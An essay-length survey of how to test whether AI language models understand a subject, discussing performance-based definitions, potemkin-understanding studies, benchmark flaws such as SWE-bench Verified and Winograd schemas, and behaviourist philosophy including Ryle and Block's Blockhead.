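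For estimating the average mark, one literature question can be worth up to four ordinary questions, because halving the margin of error normally takes four times as many questions. If the system's programs covered nine-tenths of the scope, each remaining question would be worth between 10 and 100 ordinary ones, and about 300 clean answers would be enough.

These savings depend on the strong assumptions that the system used the procedure it gave and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. Neither assumption is safe when a language model explains itself in ordinary prose. In an example from November 2023, Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first.

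The information given doesn't determine the order in which A, B and C started. If A lasts from noon until five and B from one until four, C could start at half past twelve or at two. ChatGPT set out the facts in neat steps but wrongly inferred that C started after B because C ended before B. It gave the order as B, C, A, although one of its steps was that A started first. When reminded that events have duration, it changed the order to A, C, B and again gave reasons. An examiner who gave credit for these explanations would have credited the model with a method it did not have.

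An examiner could check the second assumption by asking the system some of the questions its procedure covers, but the explanation was supposed to make asking them unnecessary. Checking the first might mean looking inside the system, which Peirce's maxim was supposed to avoid. The assumptions are safest when the system writes a program and an ordinary computer runs it, but the examiner is then testing the system and the computer together.

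### The verdict on the language models of 2024

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that, by this definition, the language models of 2024 did not understand any nontrivial field. Most could pass in a field as narrow as the capitals of countries, but in larger or more demanding fields they gave ridiculous answers too often. The paper supports this with the ChatGPT example and the claim that such mistakes were not rare. It does not report testing any model on thousands of randomly chosen questions.

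Developers have since replaced the models that verdict was about several times. Nobody seems to have published results from the full test on a newer model. High scores on ordinary benchmarks can't replace that test, because an average does not separate wrong answers from ridiculous ones. Even a perfect score on 500 random questions would rule out only rates of ridiculous answers above 0.6%.

Other researchers have since used different standards. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) requires a model to show three dimensions of understanding. One is following the instructions, since a model that misreads the task has already failed to understand it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, citing their systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning.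 This judgement is more favourable than the one from 2024, but it does not show how often the models give ridiculous answers.

### Tests that use tasks as well as answers

If understanding has practical effects besides good answers, a better test would look for those too. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) treats scientific understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks. Its co-author Henk de Regt, a philosopher, distinguishes understanding from the feeling of it. The paper rejects the argument that language models can't understand because they don't work like human brains, since understanding might be possible through different mechanisms and we rarely inspect the mechanisms when we judge each other. It also denies that understanding is a kind of knowledge, because knowledge has to be true, while scientists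 gain understanding from idealised models and from theories that later turn out to be false.

Their test has three levels. "What" questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. "Why" questions ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. "W-questions" ask what would happen if things were different. For a weight bouncing on a spring, examples are how the time of each bounce would change if the spring were stiffer, and what would happen if the spring broke. Someone who has only memorised an explanation may be able to answer the "why" question, but to answer w-questions they need to know how to use the explanation and when it stops applying.

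Barman and colleagues keep all three levels of question because they think understanding comes in degrees. A system that can answer w-questions should be able to answer "why" questions too, but they think a test made up only of w-questions would give no credit for partial understanding. They want experts in each field to write the questions and to keep the answers off the internet. In 2024 this benchmark was only a proposal. Middlebrooks reports in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that de Regt was still working on a common measure for people and machines in November 2025.

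Barman and colleagues also revise a test that Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which a machine teaches a scientific theory to a student. A referee then questions both, and if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a machine that understood the theory could fail because its student learned poorly, and one that didn't could pass because its student ended up equally wrong. They would test the machine separately, and measure its teaching by giving the student different questions on the same material before and after the lesson.

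In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson (2017) hold that a system understands something to the extent that it has an accurate internal model of how the thing's parts relate to each other and to other things. This is understanding in the functional sense. Their evaluation includes practical tasks, but they deny that performing well is the same as understanding. Since examiners usually can't read the model directly, they look for four signs of it: predicting what the thing will do, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and recreating it.

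Their example is an adder, an electronic circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives their sum in binary. A change of input takes time to reach the output. To test prediction, the examiner can ask what output certain inputs will produce, or which inputs could have produced a certain output. To test whether the system can achieve a goal, the examiner might ask it to turn one output on before a deadline while keeping another wire off, when it controls only two of the inputs. To test explanation, the examiner can ask why an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, has just switched on. If one input was already on and the other has just changed, a good explanation identifies the one that changed. For the last test, the system might have to build an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which turn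 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

Someone could pass a simple version of the prediction test by rote. Three inputs have only eight combinations, so a table with eight rows gives the final output for each. The table does not help with the deadline or with building an OR gate. Bieger and Thórisson think that a system without understanding could pass some of the four tests but is unlikely to pass all of them. They also allow that a system with an accurate model of the circuit might fail a test because it is bad at reasoning backwards from effects to causes.

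In practice, Bieger and Thórisson would mostly agree with Leyton-Brown and Shoham. Both pairs would fail the person with the eight-row table if the test were wide enough. They would disagree about a system that passed every test without a model of the circuit, such as a Blockhead with a stored reply for everything. Bieger and Thórisson would have to say that it passed without understanding the circuit, while Leyton-Brown and Shoham would say that it understood the circuit.

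Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) widen the test further in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*. They use "composition" for any process in which a system turns inputs into an output. A "verifier", who may be anyone judging the system, decides which inputs are relevant to a subject. They define the system's understanding of the subject by the complete list of those inputs and what the system does with each.

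The inputs don't have to be questions. Most people would count tasting apple juice and recognising the fruit as part of understanding apples, and a language model that handles only text can't do this. The novelist Vladimir Nabokov had his literature students draw the layout of Dr Jekyll's house. Under this theory, the novel is the input and the drawing is the output.

This could still be a theory about outward behaviour only, but Zhang and colleagues want to go further. They call anything inside or outside a system that improves its outputs a "catalyst". If Bob drives well only when a safety system prompts him, we can treat the two as one driver who understands safe driving, or we can treat the safety system as a catalyst and ask how Bob would drive without it. Researchers do something similar when they disable part of a neural network and see which abilities it loses. They learn about the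 network's internal organisation this way, although they still judge the result by what the network does.

### Who chooses the questions?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, but someone has to choose it, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. If the scope is half multiplication and half literature and the passing grade is 0.7, a system that is perfect at multiplication can pass with an average of only 0.4 on literature, provided it avoids ridiculous answers. With that literature average, it would fail if the examiner removed the multiplication questions.

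Question writers may also leave out things that seem too obvious to ask. A system might explain the causes of the First World War but, if asked, say that a general who died in 1914 could have given orders in 1916. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suspect, but are not sure, that a system without such background knowledge would eventually fail on the harder questions too. They would also let examiners add questions after noticing new ways a system can be ridiculous. This is hard on developers, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham think it is fair if the developers claim that their system understands.

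Barman and colleagues let experts choose the questions. This helps with the important questions but perhaps not with the obvious ones, which experts may be especially likely to overlook. Zhang and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the verifier and that verifiers can be wrong. Someone who can't tell English from French might watch a language model reply in French and conclude that it understands English. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the verifier too, for instance by asking which inputs are relevant to a subject and why. That test requires another verifier, so at some point people have to rely on someone's judgement.

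A defender of the definition can reply that we already talk about understanding this way. If two teachers disagree about whether a pupil understands arithmetic, it may be because only one of them has fractions in mind. Once they say which questions they mean, they may find that they agree.

This answer is less helpful for predicting how a system will handle problems nobody has thought of yet. The statistical guarantees apply only to questions drawn from the chosen scope with the chosen probabilities. If unfamiliar problems make up one question in 10,000, a system could give ridiculous answers to all of them and still stay below a ceiling of 0.05%. Inventing a better machine may mostly involve solving unfamiliar problems, so a test of understanding in machine design would have to give them far more weight.

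### Can understanding depend on a pass mark?

Suppose the passing grade is 0.7, and two pupils who never give ridiculous answers have true averages of 0.701 and 0.699. By the definition, only the pupil with 0.701 understands the subject. If the school lowers the passing grade to 0.65, the other pupil comes to understand it without learning anything. This seems wrong if understanding is a fact about the pupil. The scoring rule raises the same problem, because someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer must be to count as ridiculous.

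But many ordinary words work like this. Whether a person is tall depends on where we draw the line, but their height is still a fact about them. Similarly, a system's average mark and its rate of ridiculous answers are facts about how it performs in a given scope, and "understands" can be a convenient way to say that they are good enough. Barman and colleagues measure understanding by degree and let the threshold vary with the context, though they admit that people may disagree about where to put it. Zhang and colleagues use no threshold and just describe what the system can do.

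People can choose the line to suit a purpose, so it need not be arbitrary either. A ceiling of 0.05% on ridiculous answers may be good enough for a tutor who answers 100 questions a term. A medical service that answered 100,000 questions a day would give about 50 ridiculous answers daily at that rate, so its operators would have good reason to demand a much lower ceiling.

If understanding is defined by scores, people who agree about a system's scores can disagree only about how high a score understanding requires. A sceptic who claims that AI systems do not understand, in this behavioural sense, has to specify a field and a standard. Even in 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have said that most language models understood which cities were capitals.

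## Do exams made for people work on machines?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test can require thousands of random questions, but a teacher can often tell from ten whether a pupil understands a topic. Developers use the same shortcut when they give language models exams written for people, such as school tests and mathematics competitions, and treat a high score as a sign of broad understanding. The shortcut is reliable only if models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

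### Why short exams work on people

A haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. No exam could cover every possible poem, but a pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will apply that rule to every poem she reads or writes, so one well-chosen poem will reveal her mistake.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues, states this idea formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as all the poems that might be haikus. An interpretation *f* gives each string the value 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have, and *M* the set that language models can have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of strings for which this holds:

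if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

So a person who judges everything in the keystone set correctly must have the concept right. Suppose people have only three ideas of a haiku: the correct one, one that requires lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and one that accepts any three-line poem. Suppose a machine counts syllables correctly but rejects any poem that mentions a taxi. The table shows which poems the machine and people with each idea would call a haiku.

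| Poem | Correct idea | 5-8-5 idea | Any three lines | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5-7-5, about frost | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B: 5-8-5, about frost | no | yes | yes | no |
| C: 5-7-5, about a taxi | yes | no | yes | no |

A pupil who accepts any three lines also gets poem A right, so it is not a keystone. Poem B is a keystone by itself because only a pupil with the correct idea rejects it. The machine also rejects poem B, so it passes an exam that no confused pupil could pass, but it gets poem C wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

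They conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for language models if *M* = *H*, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The test would also work if models made only some of the mistakes people make, or made new ones that the keystone questions happened to catch. An examiner who knew about the taxi fault could add poem C and still have an exam of two questions. Short exams for machines are therefore possible in principle, but someone first has to find out how machines go wrong, and random sampling is safer until then.

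### Models that can define a concept but not use it

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the missing last word of a poem's third line, where the other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". It chose "soft", although the word had to rhyme with "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

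To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to classify examples of the concept, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

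The potemkin rate is the rate of wrong answers on these tasks after a correct definition. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is easy to misread. A model that guessed would get half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, and the paper doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. The 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of these questions wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so 0.40 means 40% wrong. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

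A definition alone may be too short an exam, even for a person. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried longer keystones, made up of a definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether a model that passed would get ten more classifications right. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

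A wrong answer could come from a consistent but mistaken idea, like the pupil's 5-8-5 rule, or from having no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models to produce true and false examples of each concept, and then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own examples fitted the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (an incoherence score of 0.22, which is again doubled). GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, less than 2%. The test measures only consistency, so a model that always applied the 5-8-5 rule would get a perfect score.

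The last test needs no human markers. When a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it has to write five related questions and answer them. It also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer, then grades both versions. One of Anthropic's Claude models once wrote a question about two people, in which one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

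In this test the rate was 0.62, which means that about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If the grader rejects an answer meant to be correct, the model either got the question wrong or misunderstood as a grader. The rate misses errors that the model makes in both roles. However, some disagreements may have other causes. The model might write an ambiguous question, or fail to make the "wrong" answer wrong. The instructions also tell the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so it could reject a right answer for a careless step.

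### Would people have done better?

Mancoridis and colleagues' framework compares models with people, but their study did not give people the same tasks as the models. They make only the qualitative claim that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support it with selected examples. Experts labelled many of the examples and answers but did not take the exam themselves.

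The lack of a human comparison matters because some of the tasks are hard. In one, the model must create a game with three options for each player and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Sometimes every payoff must also be different. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed all of its generation tasks in game theory, but many economics students who can define Pareto optimality might fail this one too.

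Other tasks have debatable answers. In the classification tasks on psychological biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and their answers were marked against the majority opinion of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 31% of these wrong, but it made no mistakes when it wrote its own examples of biases or added a line that changed whether a post showed one. It may have understood the biases as well as the psychologists did and judged some of the posts differently.

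*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticises the missing human baseline. It points out that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a haiku but not write one is making a mistake that people often make too. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people's error rates would be below 20 to 30%. It also criticises the doubling, but wrongly halves the error rates for generating and editing, so it reports 20% where the models got 40% wrong.

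A wrong answer also need not come from a misunderstanding. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models. A person who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired, and a model may have an ability that something else prevents it from using. For example, models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", usually because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens may also make it harder to count syllables or detect rhymes, which could partly explain the haiku and ABAB failures but would not explain the failures in game theory.

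*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives some more direct evidence that models and people misunderstand differently. It asked people and three models to state the rules behind puzzles made of coloured grids. Some of the rules gave the right answer but were not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. In those cases the models' rules mentioned objects much less often than usual, while people's rules showed no such drop. This suggests that when people miss the intended rule they still tend to think about the objects in the picture, whereas models more often use some other pattern. However, the evidence covers only the wording of the rules, and only one type of puzzle.

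### Do newer models still do this?

The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them. No one seems to have published results for 2026 models on the same 32 concepts, but researchers have run similar tests.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the study to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* also added five tasks for each rule. The model had to write a program that carries out the rule, say which of five pairs follow it, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

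Five models attempted 400 public puzzles: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They solved between 63% and 89% on the ordinary task, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The ordinary score was also a poor guide to how the models ranked on the extra tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five extra tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

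Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues found that the models passed all five more often than independence would predict, since some puzzles are easier than others in every respect. But on 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training, they passed all five tasks in only 1% to 8% of cases.

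Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They see the disagreement as a potemkin-like failure, because the model contradicts a rule it has stated correctly. The low figure is not surprising by itself, since a correct program would nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, but it does rule out that most of the errors came from a mistaken rule that the model applied consistently.

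The model also did each task in a fresh conversation, without access to its earlier program. A person who had just written out a rule would remember it, but the model had to work it out again and could succeed once and fail the next time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both.

To see how much of the trouble was simple unreliability, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. Trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating one typical task five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Varying the task found more failures, but most of the gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably appeared even when the task stayed the same.

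These results show that a model's success on the ordinary task did not guarantee success on related ones, but not how much worse the models were than people. Most of the models ran with little reasoning effort, and people did not do the five tasks. For the new puzzles, two or three team members attempted the ordinary task, and a puzzle stayed in the set if at least one of them solved it.

Two other papers describe gaps between related abilities. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models can explain principles they cannot reliably apply, and attributes this to separate internal pathways for explaining and doing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares models' ability to judge whether an answer is acceptable with their ability to list all acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one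 set of problems. Their listing scores were lower, by 0.26 for GPT-5.1 and 0.08 for Opus 4.8, and both models had a large gap on code. People also recognise answers they would not have thought of, so such a gap is not obviously inhuman.

If a potemkin is just a failure to use a concept one can define, the claim that potemkins are everywhere is well supported for the older models. The models of early 2026 still did worse on closely related tasks than their success on one task suggested. The stronger claim, that no person would give such a combination of answers, is still mostly untested.

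### Scores that were too high or too low

The Winograd schemas, an earlier test of understanding, had a similar history. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 and named them after Terry Winograd, who had devised the first example. A typical schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", followed by the question of what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle either question, but anyone who knows about trophies and suitcases finds both easy. Levesque hoped that a machine would need such knowledge too, and that statistics about words would not be enough.

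By 2019 several language models were getting more than 90% of the schemas right, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The models may have had the everyday knowledge, or they may have found cues in the wording that the designers had overlooked. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the second possibility by collecting about 44,000 similar problems and filtering out those that a model could solve from such cues. On the remaining problems, the best models of the time scored between 59% and 79%, while people scored 94%. The models' success on the original schemas was therefore partly due to something narrower than the everyday knowledge Levesque meant to test.

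A score can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the tests that come with each bug. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, published in February 2026. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them would reject some correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, so a pass might reflect memory.

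That is 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark, on which a model could fix the bug and still fail. OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them, so the faults are probably less common in the other 362. Without correcting for both issues, nobody can tell whether a model's true ability is above or below its score.

Leaked problems inflated older models' scores far more than newer models'. *BenchChecker* (2026) compared models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified before and after removing the leaked problems. The difference was 42.5% for models from 2023 and 5.2% for those from 2025, and models with higher scores lost less. So some of the rise in scores since 2023 reflects real improvement.

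Even with no leaks, a test can be too easy to pass. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gave three generations of Claude models 112 security flaws to repair. The models came close to a perfect score when the researchers checked each repair by running a known attack to see whether it still worked. Their scores on tests written by the software's own developers also improved from one generation to the next, but remained well below that. A repair can stop an attack by disabling something the program needs, and repeating the attack would not reveal this.

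### Which system took the exam?

It's usually clear who is answering when a person sits an exam, but often not when an AI does. An agent is an AI system that acts and adjusts to the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model together with a "harness", ordinary code around the model that writes its prompts, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened so far.

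*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Both scores are for the same model and came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap doesn't reflect progress over time.

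The two scores measure different systems, and neither is the one that shows what GPT-6 Astra "really" understands. A student's marks with and without notes are likewise both facts about the student's abilities. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it gives none of them special help. The higher score is more useful for judging what people can now do with the model, provided they can use the same harness.

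The more important question is whether the same harness works for unfamiliar problems. If it does, we can treat it as part of a system that is good at solving them. If people have to design a new one for each kind of problem, some of the ability belongs to those people. Testing the unchanged harness on other kinds of problem could distinguish these cases, which the two scores can't do.

### Narrow tests and broader ones

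Potemkins are failures of performance, so they don't rule out performance as the standard for understanding, though people sometimes take them to. We can tell that GPT-4o misapplied the ABAB scheme without looking inside the model, because it wrote "soft" where the poem needed a rhyme for "out". The framework also defines a correct understanding by answers, since an interpretation is correct only if it agrees with *c* on every string in *X*.

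Leyton-Brown and Shoham could therefore accept the whole study. They would say that a scope for "haiku" should include writing and recognising haikus as well as defining them, and that a model which gets 27% or 40% of such tasks wrong may not meet the standard. WinoGrande likewise used more problems of the same kind to expose the weakness of the Winograd schemas, and the developers' tests exposed the weakness of repairs that only stopped a known attack. People found the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified by examining the tests themselves, but they were still correcting a judgement about whether the models' repairs worked.

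These failures are evidence against relying on narrow tests and against assuming that an exam that works for people will work for machines, but not against judging understanding by performance over a wide enough range. If potemkins are evidence that models don't understand, then finding fewer of them would be some evidence that models do. A sceptic who would deny that models understand however well they performed is not basing that denial on the failures.

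## Is a performance test just behaviourism?

If two systems would give the same answer to every question in a scope, then by Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition either both understand the field or neither does, whatever goes on inside them. Critics object that this is behaviourism. They think of understanding as something that normally produces good answers, so a definition based only on the answers leaves it out.

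### Three claims about performance

Someone who defends a performance test could mean any of these:

- performance is evidence of understanding;
- performance is the only evidence of understanding we can get;
- performance is what understanding is.

Only the last claim is behaviourism about the mind. A teacher who sets an exam treats performance as evidence of understanding, and she can do so even if she thinks understanding is a state of the brain or the soul, as long as pupils in that state usually answer better. Bieger and Thórisson also treat performance as evidence when they set tasks to find out whether a system has an accurate internal model.

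The claim that performance is our only evidence of understanding is stronger, and it is probably false. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of an AI textbook, points out that in ordinary life we never have direct evidence of other people's mental states. But we have indirect evidence besides their answers. If a teacher learns that a pupil stole the answer sheet, she will give less weight to his perfect score. With a machine, engineers can also read the program. Even if performance were our only evidence, it would not follow that understanding is performance. Astronomers long had no evidence about distant stars except their light, but they did not conclude that stars were nothing but light.

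Leyton-Brown and Shoham make the behaviourist claim, at least about understanding, when they use Peirce's maxim to argue that there is no deeper fact behind the answers. Chalmers only stipulates how he will use the word "intelligence", so he doesn't make that claim.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes the behaviourist claim easier to take seriously by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. The idea of a boy faking a cold to miss school makes sense because a cold has a hidden cause, a germ, which the boy lacks. But if someone has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it sounds silly for a friend to say that he is only faking fluency, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. Behaviourists think understanding is like fluency, while their opponents think it is like a cold, which someone can appear to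 have without having it.

### Hempel and Ryle

In 1935 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that statements about minds are shorthand for statements about bodies and behaviour. He held that the meaning of a statement lies in how we would check it. So "Paul has a toothache" means that Paul cries, that he says his tooth hurts when someone asks what is wrong, that he has a decayed tooth, and so on. Philosophers call this view logical behaviourism. It is a claim about what mental words mean, whereas many psychologists studied behaviour because they could measure it. Hempel later gave up the view.

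Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) uses dispositions, rather than lists of checks, to explain many mental words. A glass, for example, is brittle if it would break easily when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In a passage that Ned Block quotes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ryle says that to have a disposition is "not to be in a particular state or to undergo a particular change". On this view, to call someone intelligent is to describe what they can and would do, not to name a hidden cause of it.

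Ryle's best-known argument for this is about knowing how to do things. He concluded that knowing how to play chess is a skill that players exercise in their moves, and that it need not consist in knowing truths about chess. He was rejecting the common assumption that an action is intelligent only if the agent first thinks of a rule and then applies it. People can also think of rules intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of thinking, nobody could ever begin. He treated understanding similarly, arguing that a spectator needs some competence at chess to understand what a player is doing.

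This doesn't commit Ryle to accepting every good performance. He imagines a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that upsets his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he probably wouldn't repeat the move in the same position, and he can't explain the threat he was under. They reach this verdict by considering more of what he does and would do, not by looking for a hidden process. A behaviourist can use the same method to fail a pupil who has memorised ten sums, or a model that defines a rhyme scheme and then misapplies it.

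### Pretenders, Spartans and ice cream

Most philosophers came to reject behaviourism as a theory of the whole mind. Block reviews three standard objections to it, which he thinks refute behaviourist accounts of belief, desire and pain.

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that no behaviour follows from a single mental state. A behaviourist can't define wanting an ice cream cone simply as being disposed to take one when it is offered, because a person who wants one will take it only if she believes it is ice cream and has no stronger conflicting desire, such as not wanting to owe the other person a favour. So the behaviourist cannot define either desires or beliefs without mentioning the other. The same movements can also be different actions if they have different mental causes. In Block's example, the movements of throwing something might instead be a dance to shake off ants.

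Hilary Putnam argued against behaviourism by imagining "super-Spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, and a still tougher community who won't even talk about pain. They have pain without any disposition to show it. Perfect actors could show every sign of pain while feeling none. A simpler objection is that a completely paralysed person can be in pain and unable to show it.

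A behaviourist may reply that the super-Spartans *would* cry out if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. This is reasonable, but it refers to a desire again. One can try to avoid this circularity by defining all the mental states together through their relations to each other, but that abandons behaviourism and leads to functionalism.

The objections are weaker against a definition of understanding alone. Leyton-Brown and Shoham aren't trying to explain desire, so they can assume that a pupil wants to answer correctly. Without that assumption, their definition would wrongly imply that a pupil who understands arithmetic but deliberately fails her exam to stay in the same class as a friend doesn't understand it. They could avoid this by asking what a pupil is able to answer instead of what she does answer.

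Someone who feels no pain can act as if he did, but it is much harder to imagine someone who doesn't understand arithmetic pretending to by giving good answers to every arithmetic question. Block accepts that the standard objections to behaviourism show only that good behaviour isn't necessary for intelligence, and leave open whether it is sufficient. He wanted to show that it isn't sufficient.

### Block's improved Turing test

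Block made the behaviourist definition as strong as he could before arguing against it. He was writing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, so his argument also applies to understanding.

A crude definition says that a machine is intelligent if it passes Turing's test. This treats the test as infallible, but a machine could pass by luck or fail for some irrelevant reason. Defining intelligence as the *disposition* to pass avoids this problem but still relies on a human judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a stupid one. Block's example of a stupid machine is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's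 secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore removes the judge. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a series of replies "sensible" without mentioning minds. Intelligence is then the disposition to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be", which includes remarks that nobody happens to make. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition also covers every question in the scope, not only those on the exam.

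Finally, Block replaces "disposition" with "capacity". A paralysed person, or an intelligent machine that has decided to act stupid, still has the capacity to reply sensibly. A strict behaviourist might object to this version, because a person's capacities depend partly on her internal states. Block allows it because he thinks even this version fails.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is unimaginably large but finite, because there are only so many strings of letters they could type in that time. Suppose that a large and clever team records every conversation in which the second party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

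The machine that uses this list is very simple. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth, and so on for an hour. The list contains a sensible reply to whatever the interrogator types.

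Other philosophers later named this machine Blockhead. It is intelligent by the improved definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

Blockhead's method could also control a robot. Block argues that an intelligent being could have eyes that work like a camera, sending the brain pictures made of black and white dots. It could then receive only a finite number of series of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list those too, and a robot could look up its movements in the same way. A definition of understanding that covered everything a system can do, such as obeying commands and comforting friends, would therefore face the same problem.

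Block is applying our existing concept of intelligence, though some people suspect that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He replies with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. We already think that performance can mislead us about intelligence when it merely echoes someone else's.

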